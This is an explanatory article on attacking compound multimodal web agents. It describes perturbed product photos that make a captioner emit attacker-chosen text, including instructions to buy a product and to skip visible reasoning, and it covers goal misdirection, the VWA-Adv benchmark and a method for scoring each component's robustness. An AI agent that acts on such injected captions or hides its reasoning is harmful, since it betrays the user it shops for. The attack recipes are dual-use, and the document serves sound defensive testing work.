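# Attacks on captioners, text extraction and reflection modules in compound multimodal agents

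## How compound multimodal agents process images, and what an attacker can change

A multimodal agent is a program that operates a website or a computer for a user, working from both screenshots and text. The user types a request, and the agent clicks, scrolls and types until it finishes or gives up. The agent's core model, which chooses these actions, is a vision-language model, meaning a language model that also accepts images. Many agents contain other models too, such as one that describes each picture in words or one that checks whether the finished job matches the request. An agent in which several models or modules pass their outputs to one another is called a compound agent.

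Much of the input to these parts comes from strangers. On a shopping site, sellers upload the photos and write the descriptions, and any seller can try to add something that misleads the agent. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) changed a single image on a page too slightly for a person to notice. This got agents to carry out a goal the attacker chose in up to 67% of test tasks.

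### One shopping task, step by step

The agents in those experiments come from *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with three simulated websites that run on the researchers' own machines: a classifieds site with 65,955 listings, a shop with product data from Amazon, and a Reddit-style forum with 31,464 posts. All 910 tasks on these sites require the agent to interpret images.

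*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (Wu, Koh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, gives the example of a user who wants the agent to add the planter with the most plants to the cart. The browser opens a page of planters. A script draws a numbered box around every element that the agent could click or type into, a technique called Set-of-Marks. The agent's software takes a screenshot of the numbered page and compiles a text list of each element's number and any text in the element. The core model can then answer "click 30" instead of working out a position in pixels, which many models of the time had never learned to do.

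A photo has no text to put in the list, so the captioner supplies a short description, such as "a white pot with three succulents". It processes one image at a time, and the software writes each description into the list beside the image's number.

The core model now receives the user's request, its previous action, the numbered screenshot and the list with its captions. It writes some reasoning in ordinary language and then one action. VisualWebArena allows twelve kinds of action, including clicking, typing and switching tabs. The browser carries out the action, the page changes, and the cycle repeats until the core model issues a stop command, with an answer for the user if the task needs one.

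Some agents, called reflexion agents, have an evaluator that receives the record of the whole attempt and decides whether it met the user's goal. If it didn't, the evaluator writes a critique, called a reflection, that goes into the core model's input for another try. Other agents check actions before taking them. The core model proposes several actions, a value function scores them, and a search procedure picks one.

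| Component | Receives | Returns | Why builders add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner | One image from the page | A short description in words | Pictures in a full screenshot are small, and a small model is cheap to run |
| Text extraction (OCR) | An image with text in it | Machine-readable text | Core models can misread small print |
| Screen parser | A screenshot | A labelled list of its text and icons | Some applications supply no usable list of their own |
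| Core model | Request, last action, screenshot, text list | Reasoning and one action | It is the part that acts |
| Evaluator | The request and a finished attempt | Acceptance, or rejection with a reflection | A second try can rescue a failed first one |
| Value function | The request and a candidate action | A score | The core model's first idea is often not its best |

Builders give the job of describing pictures to a small open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, including an attacker, in large part because of cost. One screenshot can hold twenty low-resolution pictures scattered among text and buttons, and 70% of the pages in the tests by Wu and colleagues had more than ten. Having a commercial model describe each picture separately would mean a slow, paid call for every one. The small model's captions raise the benign success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent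 achieves the user's goal when nobody attacks. Koh and colleagues used one such model, BLIP-2, and the attack experiments used another, LLaVA.

The case for adding text extraction is similar, but weaker on VisualWebArena. About 17% of the benchmark's tasks involve reading text in images, and the best agent of early 2024 completed 13.4% of those, compared with 16.9% of the rest.

### What a limit on pixels allows

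A digital photo stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each on a scale of 256 levels. An adversarial image is one whose numbers somebody has nudged so that a model misreads the picture while people notice nothing odd. Researchers cap the size of the nudge. Both papers on these agents set the cap at 16/256, which means that no number may move by more than 16 levels in either direction: a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. If $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ the change, the condition is

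$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/256,$$

where the left-hand side stands for the largest change to any single value. The cap limits how far each value moves and puts no limit on how many values move, so the attacker may alter every pixel in the picture. The figure is a convention from older work on fooling image classifiers. It is a rough stand-in for "invisible", and a careful viewer may well spot a 16-level shift in a patch of plain sky.

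Random noise of this size has very little effect on a model. The attacker has to know whether to raise or lower each pixel value, and that depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, the attacker can calculate which direction makes a chosen output more likely. They change each value slightly in that direction, bring any value that has gone over the cap back within it, and repeat the process many times. The attacker is looking for the permitted $\delta$ that maximises $\log \pi(z \mid x+\delta)$, where $z$ is the output the attacker wants and $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to it. When the model is a captioner and $z$ is a caption, this is the captioner attack.

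Even when a captioner can be downloaded, an attacker has white-box access only if they know the agent uses it. The published tests assume this knowledge, since Wu and colleagues attacked the same captioner their agents ran.

Commercial core models are black-box, so an outsider can send inputs and read outputs but cannot do the calculation above. Attackers usually turn to a transfer attack, in which they build the altered image against open models and hope that the closed one will make a similar mistake. Wu and colleagues built their version, the CLIP attack, using four models from the CLIP family, which learn to match pictures with descriptions. They altered the image so that all four would match it more closely with a false description and less closely with a true one. Transfer was uncertain because nobody outside the companies knew whether the commercial models contained anything like CLIP.

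Altering an image's pixels differs from prompt injection, where the attacker writes readable instructions to the agent in a product description or on a photo. Prompt injection requires no model weights or calculation, but a moderator can search for the words and read them, and the seller will have trouble explaining them. An altered photo looks normal, and a seller who gets caught can attribute the changes to the camera. The captioner attack combines the two methods. The altered pixels contain no legible text, but the captioner turns them into a sentence chosen by the attacker, which reaches the core model as ordinary text. Scanning the page's own text would not detect this sentence because it doesn't exist until the captioner writes it.

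### What the attacker controls, and wants

The attacker in these studies is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller or forum poster. Wu and colleagues define two levels of access. With text access, the attacker can add one piece of text to one of their own listings. With image access, the attacker can alter one image, within the 16/256 cap. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the agent's prompts or weights, other people's listings or the site's layout. The altered image fills less than 5% of the screenshot.

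The attacker also cannot predict where on the page the listing will appear or which number it will have. An attack on an image classifier can aim for one fixed wrong label, but "click element 30" is useless as a target here because the same button may be element 42 on the next visitor's page. The goal must still make sense after the page has been rearranged, and Wu and colleagues sort such goals into two kinds.

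Illusioning makes the agent misperceive an item. The agent still tries to serve the user, but it relies on false information about the item's colour, price, mileage, number of reviews or seller's email address. For example, it may buy a pot with one plant because it perceives five. Goal misdirection makes the agent pursue a different goal, such as adding a particular product to the cart regardless of what the user wanted, upvoting a particular post, or leaving praise when the user asked for a complaint.

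A defender should distinguish misdirection from illusioning. Misdirection through a caption works only if the core model treats text from the page as an instruction, so training the model to ignore such instructions ought to help. Illusioning requires only a false description, which contains no instruction to ignore and looks like any other caption.

Each test pairs an attack with one particular user request, but a real attacker does not know what the user will ask for. To check whether this matters, Wu and colleagues took attacks that had worked and ran them again from the same page with a different request. Between 56% and 87% worked again, depending on the agent and the type of attack.

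### The VWA-Adv benchmark

Wu and colleagues made VWA-Adv, a set of 200 adversarial tasks on the three VisualWebArena sites. They drew tasks from the original benchmark, ran the best available agent on each, and kept only those where it succeeded. For each of these, they randomly picked an image or a piece of text that the agent had encountered as the trigger, which is the only thing the attacker may change. They then wrote an attacker's goal from a list of templates, making sure that its success criteria differed from those of the user's goal.

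A script with hand-written criteria scores each run as 0 or 1. Depending on the task, it checks the cart's contents, the page the agent ended on, or whether the agent's answer contains the false detail. For free text such as a comment, GPT-4 judges whether the wording matches. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal. The benign success rate comes from separate runs without an attack, so it and the ASR need not add up to 100%. An agent under attack may also fail at both the user's goal and the attacker's.

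Each run starts on the page that contains the trigger, not on the site's home page. Agents take different routes to the same product, and a single agent's route varies from run to run, so an agent that started on the home page could score as robust merely because it never saw the altered image.

These choices raise both the benign success rate and the ASR. The best agent finished 17% of all VisualWebArena tasks but 82% of the selected ones, and only the randomness of commercial models kept it from finishing more. The ASR rises because an agent that can't put the right planter in the cart also can't put the wrong one there, and the selection removes most of the tasks where the agent would fail this way. Because the agent used for selection ran on GPT-4V, the benign success rates are also somewhat inflated for GPT-4V relative to other core models.

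An ASR of 30% on VWA-Adv is therefore the success rate for shopping trips that pass the altered listing, not for all trips. If one trip in five passed it, and everything else stayed equal, the rate across all trips would be 6%. It would be considerably higher for a seller at the top of the search results. The selection of tasks distorts comparisons between agent designs much less, provided that each design faces the same tasks.

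### Which agents still have separate parts

The core models in these tests were GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. All have long since been superseded, and agent design has also changed. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 300 tasks across desktops, phones and the web. The models received plain screenshots without captions or numbered elements. The benchmark still offers numbering as an option, which helps show whether a model failed because it could not locate a button. The paper describes a general move towards agents that work from screenshots, because the structural data behind an application differs between platforms and is often incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 68.5% on the tasks, compared with 77.3% for people, which suggests that strong core models no longer need much help reading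 a screen.

In Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, as of November 2026, screenshots go directly to Claude, which can request an enlarged view of a region when the text is too small to read. OpenAI documents a loop in which the model receives screenshots or page text and returns actions or code, with no captioner in between. Google's *Computer use* guide for Gemini describes much the same process.

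These systems still use more than one model. Anthropic runs separate classifiers over the screenshots to flag likely prompt injections, but still warns that instructions inside an image might override the user's. Gemini's internal safety system may label a proposed action as allowed, blocked or needing the user's confirmation.

Some agents still use a separate captioner when the core model cannot accept images. In OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, a second model then describes the picture in words and the core model receives only this text, according to the documentation page *Media understanding*. By default, OpenClaw describes only the first picture attached to a message and limits the description to 500 characters. This arguably leaves the core model in a weaker position than in VisualWebArena, where it can compare the caption with the screenshot. If the core model has vision, OpenClaw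 usually skips the description and passes the image on, so whether an installation has a captioner depends on which model its owner has chosen. The same documentation advises against older or weaker media models for agents that have tools and handle untrusted input. Nous Research's Hermes Agent similarly gives the screenshot to models with vision, while text-only models can pass the file to a separate vision tool.

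Checking modules are also in use. For agentic browsing in Chrome, Google uses a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each proposed action after the planning step, 9to5Google reports. If the critic vetoes an action, the planning model makes a new plan, and repeated failures return control to the user. The critic receives only metadata about the action, according to Google Cloud, so an altered product photo cannot reach it directly. The evaluator of a reflexion agent lacks this protection because it takes in the whole attempt.

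Browser Use, an open-source library for building browser agents, ends a run with a final screenshot and a request to a judge model. Developers can switch off the judge to save a model call, as Pydantic documents for its own integration of the library. A July 2026 version of Browser Use's *All Parameters* also lists a setting for a separate model that extracts text from pages, with the advice that a small, fast model is enough.

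## Mapping the agent and scoring each link

A single attack success rate for a whole agent doesn't show where an attack got through or what stopped it. If an altered photo has no effect, the captioner may have described it correctly, or it may have written a false caption that the core model ignored. The difference matters to anyone who plans to replace one of the two models. The Agent Robustness Evaluation (ARE), which Wu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, separates these cases by scoring what each part passes to the next.

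*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 284 attacks on agents, also advises testers to trace the whole path from the attacker's content to the final privileged action, rather than assess components in isolation. ARE is a way to do this quantitatively.

### Drawing the graph

Every component becomes a node, and an arrow (a link, or "edge" in the mathematics of graphs) runs from one node to another when the output of one is an input to the other. The drawing also needs a node for the environment, meaning everything the agent observes on the site, and a node for the end of the run. The shopping agent described earlier has four arrows:

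- photos, from the environment to the captioner
- the numbered screenshot and the page's own text, from the environment to the core model
- captions, from the captioner to the core model
- actions, from the core model to the finish

The map shows a model once for each time it runs. In a reflexion agent, the core model sends its attempt to the evaluator. One arrow leads from the evaluator to the finish, and another carries the reflection to a second copy of the core model, which tries again.

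Leaving an arrow out of the diagram is probably the worst mistake at this stage, because nobody will test that link. Logs of what each model call actually received are a safer basis for the diagram than a design document.

### Marking what an attacker can touch

Wu and colleagues colour an arrow from the environment red if it carries attacked content and blue if it doesn't. Arrows further downstream are purple. A single altered photo makes the arrow for the whole screenshot red, even though the site's owner produced nearly everything else in the screenshot.

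The colours depend on the attacker's access, so the same agent needs a separate colouring for each kind of attacker. The arrow that carries product descriptions is red when the attacker can write text and blue when they can only alter an image. One altered photo can start several red arrows, since it may reach the captioner by itself, the core model as part of the screenshot, and the evaluator as part of the record of the attempt. Google's critic in Chrome receives only metadata about a proposed action, so it would have no red arrow. Its input would still be purple, because an attack may have produced that action.

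An attack can enter an agent at one point and cause a failure at another, so *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), which covers 274 papers, records the two points separately. For example, text that an attacker plants in an agent's memory has no effect until the agent retrieves it. Similarly, a captioner attack enters at the captioner and causes harm when the core model acts on the caption.

### Scoring a link

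Wu and colleagues first score each output separately. The adversarial influence of an output $c$, such as a caption, is the highest attack success rate that $c$ could cause, whatever models come after it, if the attacker doesn't reach any of those models directly. They write this as $\text{AdvIn}(c)$. They assume that the same actions always have the same results, so the influence of any output is either 0 or 1. On a live site, where an item may sell out during a run, it could be between the two.

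| Output on the link | Its influence is 1 if |
|---|---|
| Observation | It comes from the part of the environment that the attacker can change |
| Caption | A core model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal |
| Action | It leads to the attacker's goal |
| Reflection | A core model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal |
| Nothing, because this branch did not run | Never (the influence is always 0) |

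The edge weight of a link $e$ is the average influence of what passes along it:

$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\left[\text{AdvIn}(c)\right]$$

Here $p_e$ is the distribution of outputs on the link when the agent runs under attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. When every influence is 0 or 1, the weight is the share of runs in which the link carried an adversarial output.

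Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a captioner whose captions promote the attacker's goal in 80% of runs and a core model that follows such captions half the time. Over 100 runs, the captioner produces 80 adversarial captions and the core model acts on 40 of them. The link from the captioner to the core model has a weight of 0.8, because a core model that always followed the adversarial captions would have achieved the attacker's goal 80 times. The link out of the core model has a weight of 0.4, because only 40 runs contain actions that lead to the attacker's goal, and no later component could turn the other 60 into successes unless the attacker could also reach that component.

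A link scores zero in any run that doesn't use it. For example, if the evaluator accepts 40% of first attempts, the core model doesn't try again in those runs, so no link into the repeat attempt can weigh more than 0.6. Each run finishes by only one branch, so with this scoring the weights on all the links into the finish add up to the agent's overall ASR.

### Reading a component, and reusing its score

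Comparing the weights on a component's two sides shows how much of the attack it blocks. In the example, the photo enters the captioner with a weight of 1 and the captions leave with a weight of 0.8, so the captioner blocks a fifth of the attack. The core model blocks half of what remains. A component with the same weight on both sides passes on the whole attack.

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, applied much the same idea to NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, a text-based agent that searches documents and the web, summarises the results, refines the summary and formats a report. They inserted adversarial text directly into the search results. This meant they did not have to write a poisoned document that the search step would retrieve, and they could rule out failed retrieval as the reason an attack failed. They then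 scored the output of three later steps from 0 to 1 by how far the attack had succeeded at each.

They ran 22 attack scenarios with 21 attacks each and repeated every attack five times. For attacks placed in the search results, the mean score fell from 0.38 after the initial summary to 0.17 in the final report. For harmful requests typed by the user, it rose from 0.42 to 0.44. The same steps therefore cut the score for one kind of attack by more than half and barely changed it for the other. These scores measure the output itself, not what the worst possible downstream model would do with it, so they aren't edge weights, but a tester can read the changes from step to step in the same way.

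Inserting content partway through the pipeline also works for image agents. To test evaluators and value functions, Wu and colleagues gave each component either a clean caption or one from an attacked captioner, so they could attack one component without attacking the other.

A falling weight, like a low ASR, can also result from the agent's incompetence. *MUZZLE* (2026), which describes a system that writes and refines attacks on web agents, scores an outcome as partial if the agent adopted the attacker's goal but didn't complete it, because the model stopped midway or the site prevented it from finishing. An ARE score for actions doesn't distinguish these runs from ones where the core model ignored the attack, though a more capable core model might complete some of them.

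The weight on a link depends only on what lies upstream of it, so a tester who has scored a captioner's output can keep that score while trying different core models and repeat only the measurements from the core model onwards. Wu and colleagues reused a weight this way when they considered a defence in which the core model captions each image itself and overrides any text that disagrees. They had already measured how often the CLIP attack corrupts such captions, and took that weight, 0.38, as an upper limit on the attack's success against the defence. A captioner's score no longer holds if the builder changes the captioner or its prompt, or if the attacker changes the attack.

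### When a new component helps and when it hurts

Builders often add a checking component, hoping it will catch a hijacked core model. Wu and colleagues argue that this would typically lower the weight if the new component receives nothing from the attacked part of the environment. If it does receive attacked content, it adds a red arrow with a weight of 1, and the final rate may rise.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how both can happen. Suppose an agent handles an altered photo in 100 runs, and the core model does what the attacker wants in 40 of them. The builder adds a checker that either accepts the agent's first attempt or sends it back once with a critique. If the checker sends it back, the agent makes a second attempt, which is not checked.

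| Who receives the altered photo | Adversarial first attempts | Of these, accepted | All attempts sent back | Adversarial retries | Final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core model (no checker) | 40 | – | – | – | 40% |
| Core model only | 40 | 20 | 30 | 5 | 25% |
| Core model and checker | 40 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Checker only | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 10% |

With clean input, the checker stops 20 adversarial attempts, and only 5 retries go wrong. The link from the retry to the finish has a weight of 0.05, because the 70 runs without a retry count as zero. When the photo also reaches the checker, it stops only 10 adversarial attempts. It also sends back 30 harmless ones, some with critiques that recommend the attacker's product, and 20 retries go wrong. In the last row, the core model makes no adversarial attempts by itself, but the checker's critiques lead it to make 10.

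Clean input is not quite enough to guarantee an improvement, because every rejection of a harmless attempt gives the photo another chance to mislead the core model. Let $a$ be the share of adversarial first attempts, and suppose the critique is useless, so that retries go wrong at the same rate $a$. If the checker rejects a share $r_a$ of adversarial attempts and a share $r_h$ of harmless ones, the final rate is

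$$a + a(1-a)(r_h - r_a).$$

The checker lowers the ASR only if it rejects adversarial attempts more often than harmless ones, so rejecting at random does not change it, however strict the checker is. In the table's second row, $r_a$ is 1/2 and $r_h$ is 1/6, which gives an ASR of 32%. The further drop to 25% comes from critiques that steer the retries away from the attacker's goal.

Attacked content can therefore make the checker accept the wrong attempts, and it can turn the critique into another message from the attacker. Wu and colleagues observed both effects in real evaluators.

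### How far to trust a weight

A weight is an upper bound on the attack's success rate along that path, and the actual rate may be far lower. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, the link from captioner to core model had a weight of 0.92, but the attack succeeded in 31% of tasks. A high weight early in the graph is a reason to test the later links. A low weight is more informative because it limits what that attack can achieve along that path with any core model. If only 3% of captions are adversarial, the captioner attack can't succeed more than 3% of the time, even if the core model follows every adversarial caption.

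Scoring also requires deciding which outputs count as adversarial. VWA-Adv uses scripts to classify actions. Classifying captions and reflections requires judging what a perfectly obedient core model would do with them, which may depend on the user's request. For example, a caption that adds two succulents to a pot is adversarial if the user wants the fullest planter, but harmless if the user wants the cheapest.

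A language model can serve as the judge, with some error. Ghosh and colleagues compared scores from their judge, GPT-4.1, with human labels on 99 final reports. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, the two matched exactly for 76.8% of reports and were within half a point of each other for 98%. The judge's average score was slightly lower than the human average, 0.27 against 0.30.

Even a much better judge can distort the low weights. Suppose it misses 10% of adversarial captions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the true weight is 0.40, the tester will measure 0.39, because the errors nearly cancel. If the true weight is 0.05, the tester will measure about 0.09, so a component that blocks nearly everything will appear to let through almost twice as much as it does. If different judges score the captions and the actions, a gap between the two weights may come from the judges rather than the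 core model.

Comparisons between link weights need similar care. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. Its examples are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests, but the same conditions apply here. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this test whatever its sample size. So would a comparison between a captioner attacked with full access to its parameters and a core model attacked without such access, if it were used to conclude that the core model is inherently more robust. The number of tries also matters, since the success rate of a single attack is a different quantity from that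 of the best of twenty. Small samples also make small differences hard to detect. A weight of 0.4 measured on 200 tasks has a 95% margin of roughly plus or minus seven percentage points.

The name "upper bound" may mislead people, because ARE's score for a link covers the worst case in the downstream components but only the attack that the tester used. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on the risk. The 0.38 they reused is a ceiling for the CLIP attack as they ran it, and a better attack on the same component could exceed it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations test a fixed attack strategy, and that defences typically do worse when the attacker can query the defended system and refine the attack.

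*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on eight web agents and nine simulated sites. Its adaptive attacker observes the outcome of each run, has a language model rework the attacks that nearly succeeded, and picks the most promising version to try next. It succeeded in 20.4% of runs, compared with 15.2% for a non-adaptive attacker given the same tasks and number of runs. Averages can also understate what a patient attacker could achieve. In the NVIDIA tests, attacks succeeded at least once in 19 of the 22 scenarios, including some with very low mean scores.

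Testing parts separately can't show what happens when an attacker reaches two at once. Using an edge weight means assuming that the attacker touches nothing further downstream, and Ghosh and colleagues used a single entry point in each scenario. In *DoomArena*, Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) attacked text-based agents doing 192 shopping tasks by hiding instructions in a banner, a pop-up or both. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, banners succeeded in 40.6% of tasks and pop-ups in 42.7%. If the two had worked independently, the combination would have succeeded in about 66%. It succeeded in 97.4%, more than the two separate rates added together. Against GPT-4o, adding the banner didn't help the attacker, with success rates of 92.7% for pop-ups alone and 92.2% for the combination.

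Both of these attacks reached the same model, so the experiment doesn't directly test two components. It does suggest that testers shouldn't calculate a joint rate from separate ones. If the same photo can reach both the core model and the evaluator, the tester has to run the agent with both links attacked at once.

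## Testing the captioner

The captioner is often the easiest part of a compound agent to attack, because its weights are usually public and it receives a stranger's photo without the rest of the page. A tester needs to know how often the captioner outputs the attacker's text and how often the core model then acts on it. Most published figures combine the two rates, so they are hard to apply to an agent with a different core model.

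### From a chosen sentence to an altered photo

The attacker first writes the caption they want the captioner to produce. In tests by Wu and colleagues, some of these target captions were ordinary but false descriptions, such as the wrong colour for a motorbike. Others were instructions to the core model, for example to upvote a post or tell the user a product was unavailable. Several combined a plausible description containing a false price or mileage with an instruction to disregard the figure on the page. Illusioning and goal misdirection are therefore less distinct in these tests than in their definitions, and a core model that ignores instructions in page content might also resist some illusioning captions.

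A captioner writes its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the picture and on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole target text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_{\text{cap}}(z \mid x+\delta) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_{\text{cap}}(z_t \mid z_{<t},\, x+\delta)$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the target text, $z_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\pi_{\text{cap}}$ is the probability the captioner assigns. For an untouched photo of a flowerpot, the captioner assigns practically zero probability to a sentence about upvoting a post. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that maximizes the sum within the pixel limit.

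The cycle of small steps described earlier is called projected gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one number for each pixel value, showing how much the sum would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. The program recalculates the gradient after every step because the changes that help depend on the current picture. "Projected" refers to bringing values back within the limit, and "descent" comes from programmers usually phrasing the task as reducing an error. A photo of 500 by 500 pixels has 750,000 values, which helps explain how changes too faint to notice can add up to a large effect on the caption.

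Wu and colleagues started from the unaltered photo, saved versions as they altered it, and kept the one whose caption needed the fewest single-character edits to match the target. They ran the work on one graphics processor. The ICLR paper lists 12 target texts. The captioner reproduced 11 of them word for word, including some several sentences long that look nothing like a caption.

The core model then receives the caption as if it were page data, in the same input as the user's request. In one published example, the false caption contained instructions to pick the attacker's product and skip step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4V clicked on the wrong product and wrote no reasoning, so nobody could have spotted the attack by reading the agent's reasoning. With a clean caption, it had chosen correctly and explained its choice.

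Later work suggests that attackers can still easily control what ordinary captioners write. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), attacks designed to produce a chosen caption succeeded almost every time against LLaVA with its original image encoder. Encoders hardened by earlier methods resisted small changes to the image but largely failed when the limit on those changes was 8/255, about half of what Wu and colleagues allowed. The paper's own training methods suppressed the attacks while keeping the captions good, so an agent's vulnerability depends on which version of a captioner it runs.

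*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) altered only 7 of the 577 patches into which the captioner divides an image, and the captioner produced whatever caption the attacker chose 94–96% of the time. The attack is universal, meaning it doesn't depend on the particular photo, so an attacker with many listings wouldn't need to recompute it for each one.

### Results by core model

In June 2024, Wu and colleagues tested the attack on agents with four core models, all using LLaVA as the captioner. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that worked again when the user asked for something else.

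| Core model | ASR, illusioning | ASR, misdirection | Benign success with captions | Benign success without captions | Worked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 57% | 82% | 60% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 28% | 62% | 44% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 45% | 61% | 46% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 11% | 74% | 73% | 67% |

With the first three models, illusioning succeeded almost as often as the agents completed users' tasks without an attack. GPT-4V achieved the user's goal in 82% of tasks without an attack and the attacker's goal in 75% under attack. We would expect roughly these rates if the agents nearly always treated the caption as accurate and failed mainly for the usual reasons, such as clicking the wrong button.

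GPT-4o was a capable agent, but misdirection succeeded in only 11% of tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it to give lower priority to instructions from less trusted sources. That would fit the gap between its misdirection and illusioning rates, since a false description of a pot needn't contain any instructions. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o also resisted illusioning better than GPT-4V, although some illusioning captions did include instructions, which may account for part of the difference.

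An attack can also succeed less often because the agent is clumsy. Wu and colleagues scored individual steps as well as finished attempts. Illusioning attacks on Claude 3 Opus succeeded 70% of the time by the stepwise score and 58% by the score for finished attempts. For GPT-4V, the scores were 79% and 75%. Some of Claude's apparent resistance probably came from attempts in which it started doing what the attacker wanted but failed to finish.

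The ICLR version of the research gives lower figures than the June paper: 67% for GPT-4V and 31% for GPT-4o. Pooling alone could account for the difference, because the June paper reports illusioning and misdirection separately, whereas the ICLR paper gives one rate for all tasks. If about 55% of the tasks were illusioning, the June results would average out at the ICLR figures. Wu and colleagues give the same version names for both models in the two papers, so the lower figures don't show that the attack had weakened or that the models had improved. The two sets of 200 tasks also may not be identical, since in June the researchers sometimes rewrote the user's request to suit the attacker's goal, while the ICLR paper describes using original VisualWebArena tasks.

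In the ICLR tests, 92% of captions carried the attacker's text. Dividing GPT-4o's 31% attack success rate by 92% suggests that it acted on about a third of those captions. The same calculation gives about 73% for GPT-4V. Both agents used the same captioner, so nearly all the difference between them arose after the captioner had failed.

### When the user asks for something else

When retested with a different user request, the captioner attack worked again in 67% to 87% of cases, depending on the core model. Some target texts were written to cover a whole class of requests, such as any search for a certain kind of vehicle.

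Wu and colleagues note that these rates are higher than the original success rates. This is partly a selection effect, because they retested only attacks that had already worked once. A more cautious measure is the share of all attacks that would work under both requests. For illusioning, this is about 65 in 100 against GPT-4V (87% of 75) and about 32 in 100 against GPT-4o, assuming the repeat rate was the same for both kinds of goal. Even the smaller number is a serious problem for a shop with thousands of visitors, since the attacker makes the image once and every agent that opens the page receives it.

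### Why the caption beats the picture

Wu and colleagues gave the altered photos directly to GPT-4V to check whether they fooled the core model as well as the captioner. GPT-4V described them accurately in 95% of cases and never produced the attacker's caption. But when GPT-4V ran the agent and received both the picture and the false caption, it usually followed the caption. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models depend heavily on text when text and image disagree.

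This is plausible, but the two tests differ in more than the caption. GPT-4V received the photo alone in the first test and as a small part of a crowded screenshot in the second, where it may not have been able to make the picture out. Also, no photo can confirm or refute a claim about a seller's name or a product's position in a list, so GPT-4V could only check those captions against other text on the page. The 95% figure is therefore good evidence that GPT-4V could have caught many false descriptions of visible things had it examined each photo separately, but weaker evidence that it could see the right answer in the screenshot and followed the caption anyway.

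Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a way to separate weak visual evidence from a bias towards text. They gave four small open-weight models 2,765 questions, each with a passage that supported one answer and an image that supported another. They measured each model's preference between the two answers with only the passage, with only the image, with neither and with both. A simple sum predicted the last of these fairly well:

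$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

A positive $s$ means the model favors the text's answer. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how far the text and the image each shift the model when given alone, and $\pi_0$ is the model's leaning without either. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ show how heavily the model weighs each source when it has both. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with either the text or the image degraded, then predicted cases with both degraded. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation, depending on the model.

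With clean inputs, the passage supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image. This is to be expected, because the passage states its answer outright, while a model has to work out what an image shows. Text could therefore contribute more than the image even in a model that gave it less weight. On photos of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5 gave text evidence only about two-thirds of the weight of visual evidence, but the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong, so the text contributed nearly twice as much as the image. On scanned documents, where the text evidence was only 1.4 times as strong, the image contributed slightly more until Barua and colleagues blurred it, and even a mild blur tipped the model towards the text.

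If core models in agents follow a similar rule, the captioner attack has nearly ideal conditions. The caption states the false answer in plain words, while the true answer is in a thumbnail that may be about as informative as a blurred photo. Enlarging the image should then help the model resist the attack, even if the model itself is unchanged. However, the study used questions about single images and far smaller models than those in commercial agents.

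### Whether newer models still follow the text

All four core models in the 2024 tests have long been superseded, so their results can't be taken as a current agent's. Research since then has mostly studied conflicts between text and images outside agents. *Words or Vision* (2025) reported that models generally favour text over a conflicting image. This tendency was stronger in open models than in proprietary ones, and Claude Sonnet was the most robust of those tested.

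Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested 11 models on 920 questions about images, all of which every model could answer correctly. They then sent one misleading message arguing for a wrong answer. Average accuracy fell from 100% to about 52%, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Accuracy after one misleading message |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% |
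| GPT-4o | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.3% |

The cheaper model in each family did far worse, which should concern builders who pick a small core model to save money. The wording of the misleading message also mattered. GPT-4o kept only 26.4% of its correct answers when the message just insisted on the false claim, but 79.6% when it gave reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 59.3% under insistence but only 10.5% when given reasons. A tester who tries only one style of false caption could easily misrank these two models. However, the misleading text came from the user, to whom a model has some reason to defer, and Zhang and colleagues had switched off extended reasoning.

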